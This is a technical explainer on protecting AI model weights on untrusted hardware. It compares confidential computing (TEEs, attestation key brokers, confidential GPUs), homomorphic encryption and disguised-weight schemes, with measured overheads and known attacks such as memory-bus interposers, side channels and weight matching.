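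Protecting a whole virtual machine is more convenient because existing software runs in it unchanged. But the owner then has to trust everything inside it, including a full operating system, and a flaw in any of that code could leak the weights. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) found TDX considerably easier to work with than SGX because software needs no changes, but they consider its larger body of trusted code a weakness.

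Attestation depends on a secret key that the manufacturer builds into each chip. When software starts in the TEE, the hardware computes a short fingerprint of it, called a measurement, which changes if anyone alters the code. The hardware signs the measurement, and anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates.

### How the key reaches the model

The Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) applies this to a model that runs on a customer's own servers. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released a developer preview of the open standard in September 2026. In Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, says WCM "protects the model from the customer", whereas existing products protect the customer's data.

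The model's builder and a custodian, who runs the key broker, first sign a manifest. It identifies the weights, lists the approved measurements of the serving software, and states what hardware evidence the broker must see. The exchange at each launch then goes like this:

1. The serving software starts inside the TEE and asks the broker for a challenge, a value that works only once.
2. The software creates a temporary pair of transport keys and keeps the private one inside the TEE.
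3. The hardware signs evidence that ties together the challenge, the software's measurement and the public transport key. If the policy requires a graphics card (GPU), the GPU supplies signed evidence too.
4. The broker checks the signatures and certificates, makes sure that nobody has revoked them, and compares the measurement with the approved list.
5. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the model key so that only the private transport key can open it, and sends it. Otherwise it sends nothing.
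6. The serving software recovers the model key and decrypts the weights in protected memory.

The challenge stops the operator from recording a machine's evidence, changing the software, and then replaying the evidence. The transport key stops the operator from forwarding genuine evidence from a protected machine to obtain the weights' decryption key on an unprotected one.

The broker also has to know in advance which manifest to apply. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Siddique points out that valid signatures alone don't establish a policy's authority. An attacker could write a lax policy and sign it with their own keys.

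WCM's authorisation also expires. The serving software must renew it regularly or stop serving and wipe the key, which gives the owner a way to end a licence. This safeguard depends on the approved software working as intended and on a clock that the operator can't hold back. Siddique adds that a Python program's record of deleting a key doesn't prove that the key is gone from memory.

### What the public demonstration tested

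Siddique ran the public example with two measurements. The broker released a placeholder key for one and refused the other because it wasn't on the list of approved measurements. All 91 tests in the accompanying suite passed. They cover signatures, key release, custody while the model runs, and models derived from the original.

All of this ran without secure hardware. Help Net Security reports that the public example runs the broker and the serving software in one ordinary Python process and gives them made-up evidence. The test suite uses artificial certificates and skips the cryptographic checks on GPU evidence. The demonstration therefore shows that the code correctly judges the evidence it receives. It doesn't test the protected memory or encrypted key delivery, and it used no model weights.

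OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers hosted by Microsoft and Google. This is better evidence, but it comes from the company, and cloud data centres are an easier setting than the premises of a customer who might want to copy the weights.

Even with perfect hardware, a measurement identifies the software without showing that it is safe. If an approved server program has a function that exports the weights, running it inside the TEE doesn't remove that function. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a similar key broker for clusters of servers, but it overstates the protection when it claims that the hardware "mathematically proves" the enclave is secure. The signature only shows which code is running on what hardware. The document also says that the design doesn't protect against vulnerabilities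 in the application. An operator can still shut the model down, although that doesn't reveal the weights.

### What a confidential GPU encrypts

Large models mostly run on GPUs, whose memory lies outside the main processor's TEE. NVIDIA's Hopper-generation H100 extends the protection to the GPU, but only when used with a confidential virtual machine on the main processor. NVIDIA keeps much of the design secret, so Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct it from patents, presentations and experiments. Some of these sources conflict on which component produces the attestation report.

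To load a model, software in the virtual machine decrypts the file, encrypts the weights again with a key it shares with the GPU, and puts the result in a staging buffer. The buffer is ordinary memory that both the virtual machine and the GPU can access. The operator can read it too, but sees only ciphertext. The GPU then fetches the data, decrypts it and stores it in its own memory.

An H100 stores the weights as plaintext in a protected region of GPU memory, and the hardware blocks outside access to that region. The region can cover about 90% of the GPU's memory. The memory sits in the same package as the GPU, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes an attacker who opens the package to probe the connections. Before the GPU moves to another virtual machine, a security processor wipes the memory so the next user can't read leftover data.

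| Where the weights are | Hopper (H100) | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Main memory of the confidential virtual machine | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Link between main processor and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Plaintext behind access controls | Encrypted, according to Chrapek and colleagues |
| Direct links between GPUs (NVLink) | Not encrypted | Encrypted |

Chrapek and colleagues had no access to a Blackwell GPU in confidential mode, so they didn't test its memory encryption. In its architecture document, NVIDIA describes workloads on both Hopper and Blackwell as "memory-encrypted", but for Hopper this can only refer to main memory.

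The lack of encryption between H100s is a practical problem for models that need several of them, because traffic has to go through the main processors. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 GB/s between confidential machines, compared with 40 GB/s between ordinary ones. They put the largest model that fits on a single H100 at about 30 billion parameters. Blackwell servers can protect up to eight GPUs together. Intel (2026) describes a service that can check the evidence from a virtual machine and its GPUs in one step.

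### Where the slowdown comes from

Loading the weights takes little time. Tan and colleagues measured encrypted copying to an H100 at 5.83 GB/s. At that rate, a 16 GB model loads in under three seconds, and the weights then stay on the GPU.

The delay that remains comes mostly from giving the GPU its instructions. To generate one token, the main processor launches many small GPU programs, called kernels, and confidential mode adds a short delay to each launch because it has to protect the commands. The inputs and outputs also cross the link in encrypted form, but they are tiny next to the weights. The relative cost is therefore

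overhead = added time per step ÷ normal time per step

If confidential mode adds 0.5 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 6.25, the overhead is 8%. If the server handles more users at once and the step normally takes 12.5 milliseconds, the same delay adds only 4%. Software can also reduce the number of launches by replaying a recorded sequence of kernels with a single command.

A TEE on the main processor doesn't have to send weights across such a link, but every weight passes through the encryption engine each time the processor reads it from memory. Chrapek and colleagues traced much of the extra time to the parts of the model that move the most data. Processing more requests together helps here too. The H100 avoids this delay by leaving its memory unencrypted, and Chrapek and colleagues expect memory encryption to slow Blackwell noticeably.

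### Measured overheads

Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich ran the open language model Llama 2 in all three kinds of environment. Intel, whose TEEs they judge favorably, supplied hardware and some funding. On one processor, they measured throughput (tokens per second) with batches of six and latency (the wait for each token) with single requests.

| Environment | Overhead |
|---|---|
| SGX, one processor | 4.80% to 6.15% |
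| TDX, one processor | 5.51% to 10.68% |
| TDX, two processors | 12.11% to 23.81% |
| SGX, two processors | Up to 230% |
| H100, 7-billion-parameter model (throughput only) | 4.4% to 7.5% |

The H100 comparison is slightly more favourable than the others because the researchers rented the GPU and compared it with an ordinary virtual machine, while they compared SGX and TDX with a machine that had no virtualisation. Virtualisation alone added 1.82% to 5.38% overhead on the Intel processors.

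On one processor, every setup produced each token in well under 200 milliseconds, the researchers' estimate of how long a person takes to read a word. The 70-billion-parameter model needed the memory of two processors and took longer than that. Two-processor servers perform poorly partly because the link between the processors encrypts everything that crosses it. The drivers for SGX and TDX also ignore instructions about which processor's memory to use, so data often ends up in the other processor's memory and has to cross the link. Better drivers could fix this placement problem.

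The loss in throughput varied a good deal with batch size. With the smallest Llama 2 at 16-bit precision, TDX reduced throughput by 7% to 10% for small batches and about 2% for a batch of 64. The loss rose again to 4% to 7% at a batch size of around 512. Latency showed no clear trend with batch size. On the H100, the loss in throughput fell from 7.5% to 4.4% as batches and inputs grew.

The abstract of *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that processor TEEs have overheads below 10% for throughput and 20% for latency. The 23.81% overhead for TDX on two processors exceeds both figures, so the abstract slightly understates the overhead for larger models.

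TDX is slower than a confidential H100 but can be cheaper per token. At the cloud prices the researchers used, the H100's tokens cost up to twice as much when batches were small, but the difference disappeared at a batch size of 128. An owner with a small model and few users may therefore not need a confidential GPU.

### NVIDIA's figures for Blackwell

NVIDIA claims that confidential mode on its newer Blackwell GPUs delivers up to 98% of normal inference performance. The figure comes from NVIDIA's own test, which ran Qwen 3.5, an open model with 397 billion parameters, on a B300 server. The table shows how much throughput the server lost in confidential mode.

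| Simultaneous requests | 1,024-token inputs | 8,192-token inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

Only two of the 14 settings lost 2% or less. The average loss is 3.9%, so "about 96%" would be a fairer summary than "up to 98%". For the shorter inputs, the loss mostly grew with the number of requests until there were 128, the opposite of what happened on the H100. NVIDIA says larger pieces of work reduce the effect of slow launches, but this doesn't explain the trend in its own table.

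NVIDIA says it measured the time to the first token, but the table doesn't include it. The test's baseline ran without an option for faster communication between GPUs, so the loss could be larger against the fastest ordinary setup. Still, the results are close to those from ETH Zurich, and a loss of less than 10% looks realistic for a well-configured GPU server.

### Encrypting only part of the memory traffic

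Earlier designs for encrypting GPU memory slowed inference much more. Zuo, Hua and colleagues proposed SEAL in *SEALing Neural Network Models in Encrypted Deep Learning Accelerators* (2021) to reduce the 39% to 60% increase in inference time mentioned earlier. Their simulated GPU had six encryption engines, each handling 8 GB/s, but its memory bus carried more than 160 GB/s, so the engines could encrypt less than a third of the traffic at full speed.

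SEAL sends only the more important weights through the engines. It ranks the rows of each weight matrix by the sum of their absolute values and encrypts the top half. It fully encrypts a few layers near the input and output.

SEAL also has to encrypt some of the data that the weights multiply. If an attacker watching the bus sees an input of 2 and an output of 6, the hidden weight must be 3. SEAL therefore encrypts every input channel that meets an encrypted row, so the attacker sees at most the product and can't work out the two factors.

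This cut inference time by 26% to 28% compared with full encryption. By these figures, inference could still take up to about 18% longer than with no encryption.

To test security, Zuo and colleagues gave an attacker 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and let the attacker label 40,000 more by querying the device. Without any stolen weights, the attacker trained a model that was about 75% accurate, compared with 94% for the original. Most studies of locked models lack this baseline. The unencrypted weights raised the attacker's accuracy to about 80% when 20% of the weights were encrypted, but gave almost no advantage when 40% or more were encrypted.

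However, the attacker retrained only the missing weights and kept the readable ones fixed. An attacker who adjusted all of them might do better, and the experiment used a single easy dataset. SEAL's advantage depends on encryption being slow, which hardware designers can also address by adding more encryption engines, as GuardNN did.

### Encrypting data for computation inside memory

An ordinary TEE doesn't suit chips that compute inside the memory, like those in Cai and colleagues' study, because it leaves only ciphertext in the memory. *YAVIN* (Fang, Tegge and colleagues, 2026) extends the trusted area to include part of the memory. The processor and the memory share a key, so each can decrypt data, compute on it and encrypt the results, and only ciphertext travels between them.

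AES is a poor fit for this memory because it uses table lookups, which the memory handles badly. YAVIN instead uses Ascon, a standard authenticated cipher for small devices that needs only simple bit operations the memory handles well, such as XOR, AND and rotation. In simulation, Ascon ran up to about 20 times faster than AES inside the memory.

The overhead still varied enormously between language models. These are some of the results at 8-bit precision, compared with the same in-memory computation without encryption:

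| Model | Matrix multiplication | Encryption and related work | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,518 s | 215 s | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 172 s | 43 s | 25.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 31 s | 56 s | 179.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37 s | 203 s | 556.8% |

Encryption took about the same time for Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS-20B, but Llama did about 40 times as much multiplication, so its percentage overhead was small. At 32-bit precision, multiplication takes much longer, so the overhead falls to between 4.3% and 154%.

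The abstract of *YAVIN* reports overheads of 34% and 9.3% for the two precisions, but only for models that the researchers consider suitable for small devices. Across all seven models, the geometric means were 82% and 27.7%. In a separate comparison on small models, YAVIN took about four times as long at 8-bit precision as an ordinary processor working on plaintext. Nobody has built the complete system, so it is not yet an alternative to confidential GPUs.

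### Learning weights from memory accesses

Encrypted memory hides its contents, but the operator can still watch how a program uses it. In *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025) recovered weights from an SGX enclave this way, without breaking any encryption. They needed full control of the operating system but no physical access.

The weakness is in the ordinary code that computes exponentials. Many networks pass each neuron's sum through a function that uses the exponential, and the usual software follows a different code path for small, medium and large numbers. The operator can interrupt the enclave after each instruction and see which page of memory it accessed, which reveals the path. By varying the input, the operator can find the exact point where the path changes.

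One version of the code changes route when the sum passes about 0.347 and again at about 1.040. Suppose a neuron computes wx + b, and the operator finds these changes at x = 0.2 and x = 0.5. Then

w = (1.040 − 0.347) ÷ (0.5 − 0.2) = 2.31

and b = 0.347 − 2.31 × 0.2 = −0.115. This made-up case leaves out complications such as negative sums, but it shows why the attacker doesn't need to see the network's output.

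Spielman and colleagues recovered every weight in the first layer of a small network with 11 inputs, and some from deeper layers. After some initial calibration, they used about 20 queries per weight and got an average error below 1%. At that rate, a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would take more than 300 million queries, so the attack isn't a practical way to copy a large language model. But it shows that the weights of a small commercial model could leak from an enclave.

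Intel leaves this problem to developers, who are supposed to write code whose memory accesses don't depend on secrets. Cryptography developers have done this for years, but machine-learning libraries are mostly written for speed, and Spielman and colleagues found similar leaks in many of them.

### Attacks on the memory bus

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small device placed between the processor and its memory. WireTap and Battering RAM targeted SGX on servers with the older DDR4 memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to current DDR5 and to TDX and SEV-SNP. Its equipment was mostly second-hand and cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000.

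WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the fact that these processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognise repeated values and work out secrets from the pattern. Intel's older SGX hardware didn't have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 MB, and Intel gave up some protection to reach a terabyte. Battering RAM instead redirects memory accesses to reach protected data.

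The most serious result for a model owner is that Chuang and colleagues extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. An attacker with such a key can sign evidence for a TEE that doesn't exist. A broker that follows every step of WCM's exchange would find a valid signature and an approved measurement, and would send the model key to an unprotected computer. The researchers also used evidence from a different computer to pass NVIDIA's GPU attestation while running their workload unprotected.

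The owner's risk therefore extends beyond the machine that runs the model. If the broker accepts any genuine processor of a given type, someone who extracts a key from one such processor can use it to request the weights. Help Net Security notes the same limit in WCM, and OPAQUE itself points to the research on physical attacks.

The chip makers don't plan to fix this. In its notice *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats that physical attacks of this type are outside the protection its products offer. AMD says the same of SEV-SNP in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and rules out mitigations. Intel recommends an integrity feature on some newer Xeon processors to help against Battering RAM, but the researchers behind that attack told SecurityWeek that software and firmware updates can't remove the vulnerability.

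The vendors' position is reasonable for a cloud data centre, where guards and locked racks keep most people away from the hardware. A TEE can still protect the weights there from other tenants, remote intruders and administrators who have only software access. Chuang and colleagues suggest that brokers also check where a machine is, or accept only particular processors in places known to be secure.

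Those checks help much less when the model runs on a customer's own premises, the case WCM was designed for, because the customer can physically attach an interposer to the approved machine. The model's owner then has to supplement attestation with contracts, inspections or tamper-resistant equipment, or keep the most valuable models in a data centre that someone other than the customer guards.

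## Can a model run without its weights ever being decrypted?

A TEE decrypts the weights inside the hardware, so someone who breaks that hardware or forges its attestation can still get them. With homomorphic encryption, the machine that runs the model never has the decrypted weights. It adds and multiplies ciphertexts and produces an encrypted answer. This is extremely slow, so other designs give an ordinary GPU a disguised copy of the weights and use a small TEE to correct its results.

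### A neuron with encrypted weights

Suppose a neuron computes 4x<sub>1</sub> + 5x<sub>2</sub>, and the owner wants a host to run it without learning the 4 or the 5. In this toy scheme, the owner's secret key is 7 and all arithmetic keeps only the last three digits, so 3,169 becomes 169. To encrypt a weight w, the owner picks a random number a and a small error e, then computes

b = 7a + 10w + e

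The ciphertext is the pair (a, b).

| Weight | Random a | Error e | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 123 | 1 | 902 |
| 5 | 58 | −1 | 455 |

For the input (2, 3), the host multiplies the first pair by 2 and the second by 3, then adds the results. This gives a = 420 and b = 3,169, which becomes 169. The owner decrypts this by computing 169 − 7 × 420 = −2,771 and adding 3,000 to get back into the three-digit range. The result is 229, or 22.9 after dividing by 10. The correct answer is 23; the difference of 0.1 comes from the errors.

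Anyone could break this version by trying all 1,000 keys. CKKS, the scheme behind most of the language-model results below, replaces the single numbers with very long polynomials. With the settings in *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026), each polynomial has 65,536 coefficients, and one ciphertext holds 32,768 values that the host can process together. CKKS also leaves a small error in its answers.

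The next layer is harder. Its inputs are the first layer's outputs, which are now encrypted, so the host has to multiply one ciphertext by another. If s is the key, decrypting a pair means computing b − as, and the product of two such expressions is

b<sub>1</sub>b<sub>2</sub> − (a<sub>1</sub>b<sub>2</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>b<sub>1</sub>)s + a<sub>1</sub>a<sub>2</sub>s<sup>2</sup>

Multiplying two ciphertexts produces a result with three parts instead of two, and the host needs a compute-intensive step called key switching to shrink it again. According to Zama's *360 Privacy for Machine Learning*, this multiplication is orders of magnitude slower than multiplying a ciphertext by an unencrypted number. Zama sells homomorphic encryption software, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the slowdown.

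### Nonlinear functions and bootstrapping

The host can only add, multiply and rearrange encrypted values, but running a language model also requires computing exponentials, dividing, and checking which of two numbers is larger. The usual solution is to replace each of these functions with a polynomial that approximates it over a limited range.

*Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) replaces one common activation function with a polynomial of degree 47. Each multiplication can at most double the degree, so computing the polynomial takes at least six multiplications in a row. In CKKS, a ciphertext can go through only a limited number of successive multiplications, called levels. This one function uses at least six of the 13 levels that Kanpak and Unat's settings allow.

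A wider range of inputs needs a polynomial of higher degree. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound on the required degree that grows in proportion to the width of the range. Language models often produce a few very large values, which widen the range for all the others. Rotating the values spreads the large ones across the rest. For example, one standard rotation turns (0.3, −0.2, 0.1, 9.7) into (4.95, −4.55, −4.85, 5.05), which roughly halves the largest value. The model's owner can build the rotations into the weights beforehand, so they add little or no work at inference.

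Choosing the next token is another problem, because the host has to find the highest score among tens of thousands without seeing any of them. Comparing the scores of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens in pairs, and keeping the higher of each pair, would take 16 rounds of encrypted comparisons. In *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data*, Avitan, Baruch and colleagues (2025) avoid comparisons by repeatedly centring the scores and raising them to a high power, usually three or four times, until the largest one stands out.

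When a ciphertext runs out of levels, the host must refresh it by bootstrapping. To do this, it runs the decryption procedure on the ciphertext using an encrypted copy of the secret key, which produces a fresh ciphertext without revealing the key to the host. *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* (2024) describes bootstrapping as more than 100 times slower than a multiplication, and Kanpak and Unat say it is roughly 1,000 times slower.

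Kanpak and Unat's system needs 1,072 bootstraps to generate one token with GPT-2 small, a model with about 124 million weights. At 0.368 seconds each, the bootstraps take 395 of the 544 seconds per token. Yu and colleagues estimate that bootstrapping takes 1.78 of the 3.02 seconds needed to run one block of Llama-3-8B.

Bootstrapping doesn't always take the most time. *MOAI* (2026) lists operations for one layer of Llama-3-8B that add up to about 24 seconds per input token. Multiplying by the layer's unencrypted weight matrices takes 18 of those seconds, and the separately listed bootstraps take about three. The balance depends heavily on how a system arranges values inside its ciphertexts.

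### Who holds the key?

In most of this research, the user holds the key and encrypts the prompt, while the server computes with readable weights. *Fast Homomorphic Linear Algebra with BLAS* (2025) describes this as the arrangement for private language-model inference, and Fan and colleagues say they don't protect the server's weights. This arrangement hides the user's prompt from the server's operator, but it doesn't protect an owner's weights when the model runs on someone else's machine.

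To protect the weights, the owner has to encrypt them and keep the key. The model's answers then come out encrypted under the same key, so the owner has to decrypt each one. A customer running the model in their own data centre can't have the key, because it would also decrypt the weights. They would need to contact the owner, or a device the owner trusts, for each answer.

If the user also encrypts the prompt under their own key, the host has to combine ciphertexts made with different keys, and the scheme must ensure that only the user can read the result. Zama gives this as one reason why encrypting the weights adds so much computation.

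An operator could trick the owner into decrypting a weight by sending it in place of an answer, multiplied by some number so that the owner doesn't recognise it. Yu, Fan, Kanpak and their respective colleagues all assume that the server follows the protocol, which excludes this kind of trick. An owner worried about theft can't safely assume this, and would need some proof that each ciphertext came from running the model before decrypting it.

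The small errors in CKKS's decrypted answers can also help an attacker recover the key. Kanpak and Unat avoid this attack because their user never sends a decrypted result back to the server. An owner who returns decrypted answers to the operator would have to defend against it, for instance by adding extra noise to each answer.

A few systems can run a model while its weights stay encrypted. In *Volley Revolver* (2022), a cloud server runs a small image classifier with both the images and the weights encrypted, and handles 32 images at once. The largest weight matrix the paper describes has 173,056 entries, while a single matrix in Llama-3-8B can have nearly 59 million.

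Zimerman, Adir and colleagues (2024), in *PowerSoftmax*, built a language model with 1.4 billion weights, which the owner can encrypt if they don't trust the server. Softmax uses exponentials to turn scores into proportions, and they replaced the exponentials with an even power. Scores of 1 and 2 become 27% and 73% under ordinary softmax, and 20% and 80% if the power is 2. Because this changes the model, an owner has to train a new one from scratch or fine-tune an existing one before encrypting it.

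### How long a token takes

All the timings below are for encrypted prompts and readable weights. Encrypting the weights as well would slow the multiplications, so an owner who wants to hide the weights would face longer times than these.

*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) automatically spreads the work over several GPUs. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) encrypts only the last 128 tokens of a conversation and processes the earlier tokens in plaintext.

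| Source | Model | Hardware | 128-token prompt | Each generated token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | One H100 | 366 s | – |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | One H100 | 94.5 s | – |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Eight H100s | 25.3 s | – |
| Park and colleagues | Llama, 7 or 8 billion weights | Eight RTX 5090s | 15 s | 1 s |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | One A100 | – | 97 s (estimate) |
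| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small | One H100 | – | 544 s |
| Kanpak and Unat | Llama-3-8B | One H100 | – | At least 1,569 s (estimate) |

The prompt times don't measure how fast a model generates text, because it processes a prompt's tokens together but generates new ones one at a time. Park and colleagues' figures come from presentation slides that list the model as Llama-3-8B, although their title refers to Llama-2-7B.

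Yu and colleagues added up timings for separate parts of the model, and their method leaves token selection outside the encrypted computation. Kanpak and Unat ran the whole loop for GPT-2 small, including token selection. They didn't run Llama-3-8B, and their estimate for it counts only the bootstraps.

Much of the variation comes from the software. You et al. measured 18.8 milliseconds for a bootstrap on an H100, about a twentieth of Kanpak and Unat's time. At that speed, GPT-2 small's 1,072 bootstraps would take 20 seconds instead of 395, but the two systems use different settings, so their bootstraps aren't directly interchangeable.

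An unencrypted model of similar size, Qwen3-8B, took 8.6 milliseconds per token in the tests described earlier. Yu and colleagues' figure is about 11,000 times higher, so a 500-token answer would take more than 13 hours. At one second per token, the same answer would take a little over eight minutes. That may be acceptable for a short medical or legal question, but it occupies eight graphics cards for one user.

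Memory is also a problem. Yu and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B's weights take up hundreds of gigabytes once encoded for CKKS, even before encryption, compared with 16 GB in an ordinary file. Encryption could double the total, because a ciphertext has two polynomials and an encoded plaintext has one.

The approximations seem to do little harm to a model's quality. Yu and colleagues measured a perplexity of 8.83 on Wikipedia text both with and without them. Kanpak and Unat tested a small character-level model and found that the encrypted version chose a different token from the unencrypted one at only one of 13 prompt lengths.

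Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* concludes that homomorphic encryption isn't ready for the scale and performance that AI inference requires, so the weights have to be fully decrypted. Park and colleagues' results make that conclusion look less certain for private prompts, but it still seems right for encrypted weights.

### Disguised weights on an ordinary GPU

A GPU can multiply disguised weights at full speed because they are ordinary numbers. Suppose the owner's layer has this weight matrix:

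W = [2, 1; −1, 3]

(The semicolon separates the rows.) The input (4, 5) gives the output (13, 11). To disguise the matrix, the owner multiplies the first row by 3 and the second by 0.5, then swaps them:

W′ = [−0.5, 1.5; 6, 3]

The GPU receives only W′ and computes (5.5, 39). The TEE stores the secret, so it swaps the two results back and divides them by 3 and 0.5, which gives (13, 11) again. It then applies the nonlinear function and sends the next layer's input to the GPU.

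The saving grows with the size of the matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the GPU does nearly 17 million multiplications and the TEE only 4,096 divisions. The TEE also doesn't have to hold the whole weight matrix, which matters on phones, where secure memory is usually scarce.

But this simple version exposes too much to the GPU. If the nonlinear function leaves positive numbers unchanged, the next layer's input is (13, 11). An operator who compares this with (5.5, 39) over several queries will learn the whole secret, because one output is always three times one of the next layer's inputs and the other is always half of the other input.

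The TEE can prevent this by adding a random mask to each input. With the mask (1, −2), the GPU receives (5, 3) instead of (4, 5) and returns (2, 39). The TEE subtracts W′ times the mask, which is (−3.5, 0), and gets (5.5, 39). Each input needs a new mask, and someone has to compute W′ times each mask in advance. That takes as much computation as running the layer, although it can happen while the device is idle.

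Research designs disguise the weights in different ways. *ShadowNet* (2023), designed for phones, transforms the weights of convolutional networks with secret scalings and reorderings. *SOTER* (2022) multiplies some layers' weights by secret scaling factors and keeps the other layers in the TEE. *GroupCover* (2024) mixes weights within groups, so each disguised row combines several original rows. *SLIP* (2024) keeps the strongest patterns of each matrix in a secure place and the rest outside it, much as LoREnc does.

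The delay comes mainly from exchanging data with the TEE. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers. If each needed four exchanges, generating one token would take 144. At an illustrative 50 microseconds each, they would add 7.2 milliseconds to the normal 8.6, an increase of 84%. Wang, Guan and colleagues write in *SLIM* that existing designs with security guarantees lose a lot of speed to frequent exchanges, and that the fast designs are insecure.

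### Matching disguised weights to a public model

Scaling a row changes its length but not its direction. If the owner fine-tuned a public model, each row still points in nearly the same direction as the public row it came from. An attacker can therefore match the rows to their public originals by comparing directions.

Suppose the public model's rows were (2.1, 0.9) and (−1.1, 3.0). Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions match. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

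| Disguised row | Similarity to public row 1 | Similarity to public row 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, 1.5) | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| (6, 3) | 1.00 | 0.11 |

The matches are obvious, so the attacker swaps the rows back. The attacker then divides each row's length by that of its public counterpart, which gives estimated scaling factors of 2.94 and 0.49. Dividing the rows by these factors gives (2.04, 1.02) and (−1.01, 3.03). These are within about 2% of the owner's secret weights, closer than the public model's weights are.

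Matching is even easier in a real model because two unrelated random rows of 4,096 numbers typically have a similarity of only about 0.016, which makes the right match stand out. *Game of Arrows* (2025) uses this kind of attack, called ArrowMatch, to recover the disguised weights of language models by comparing their directions with those of public weights.

The owner could hide the directions by mixing rows. If the two rows of W are replaced with their sum and difference, the GPU gets (1, 4) and (3, −2), and neither points the same way as a public row. *Game of Arrows* proposes a defence called ArrowCloak that also hides directions, using only light computation in the TEE.

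Mixing adds work for the TEE, which has to unmix the results. If every disguised row combines all 4,096 original rows, unmixing takes as many multiplications as the layer itself, so offloading the layer to the GPU saves the TEE no work. If rows are mixed in groups of eight, unmixing takes only about 33,000 multiplications.

Mixing alone may not be enough either. In the example, an attacker can multiply the disguised matrix by the inverse of the public one. This gives (1.02, 1.03) and (0.93, −0.95), which round to (1, 1) and (1, −1), the sum and difference used in the mixing. This calculation follows from the algebra and isn't a published attack on any of these designs. It might fail on a large matrix, where errors could build up, or against a careful design, which would add more randomness. Still, it is a reason to test new disguises against an attacker who has the public model, rather than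 one who sees only the disguised numbers.

*No Privacy Left Outside* (2024) studies designs that put part of a model in a TEE and leave the rest on the GPU. It shows that attackers can use public pre-trained models to make up for the hidden part. Its proposed defence, TEESlice, leaves only public weights on the GPU and keeps the owner's private additions in the TEE.

This works well when the additions are small, as with a low-rank LoRA adapter. The TEE then has very little to compute, and the GPU holds nothing worth stealing. The TEE still has to mask the inputs, since the operator could otherwise work out the additions from their effects. The owner also has to plan for the split before training, because an ordinary fine-tuned model has small changes to every weight and is harder to split this way.

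Matching is less of a threat to a model trained from scratch, because no public model is closely related to it. Simple disguises are still weak, however. Scaling and reordering the rows of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix hides only the 4,096 scaling factors and the row order, while the nearly 17 million weights keep their proportions within each row. A thief might be able to learn the scaling factors by retraining on a modest amount of data.

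### What each approach hides

| | Homomorphic encryption of the weights | Disguised weights with a TEE |
|---|---|---|
| What the host can learn about the weights | Only the architecture, if the scheme is secure | Every disguised value, and sometimes the originals |
| What the protection depends on | The cipher, and careful decryption by the key holder | The TEE, and a disguise that nobody can undo |
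| Who has to take part in each answer | The key holder | Only the local TEE |
| Effect on speed | More than 100 to 11,000 times slower | Roughly half speed in the example above |

The speed range for homomorphic encryption comes from the readable-weight timings and compares different models and hardware, so it is only a rough guide.

Disguising the weights still requires trusting the hardware, because an attacker who breaks the TEE gets the permutation and scaling factors and can restore every weight on the GPU. If a confidential GPU is available, running the whole model inside it avoids the risk of a weak disguise and usually reduces speed by less than 10%. Disguises make more sense on phones and older machines, where the TEE covers only the main processor.

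### Copying the model through its answers

Neither approach hides what the model does. The two-by-two layer above gives (2, −1) for the input (1, 0) and (1, 3) for the input (0, 1). These outputs are the two columns of W, so anyone who can send those inputs and read the final outputs can recover the whole matrix, however well the host's copy is protected. A full network is much harder to recover exactly, but an attacker can train a new model on its outputs, as the one in Zuo and colleagues' experiment did.

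Zama makes this point about encrypted weights and suggests keeping the model on a server the company trusts, where it can limit the number of queries. An owner who decrypts every answer can also count them. A TEE could do the same for disguised weights and stop correcting results after a set number, as long as the operator can't reset its counter.

The slowness of homomorphic encryption also limits how quickly someone can copy a model by collecting its answers. Collecting a million tokens would take about three years at 97 seconds per token, but only 12 days at one second per token. Speeding up encrypted inference therefore makes it more practical for customers but also makes the model easier to copy.
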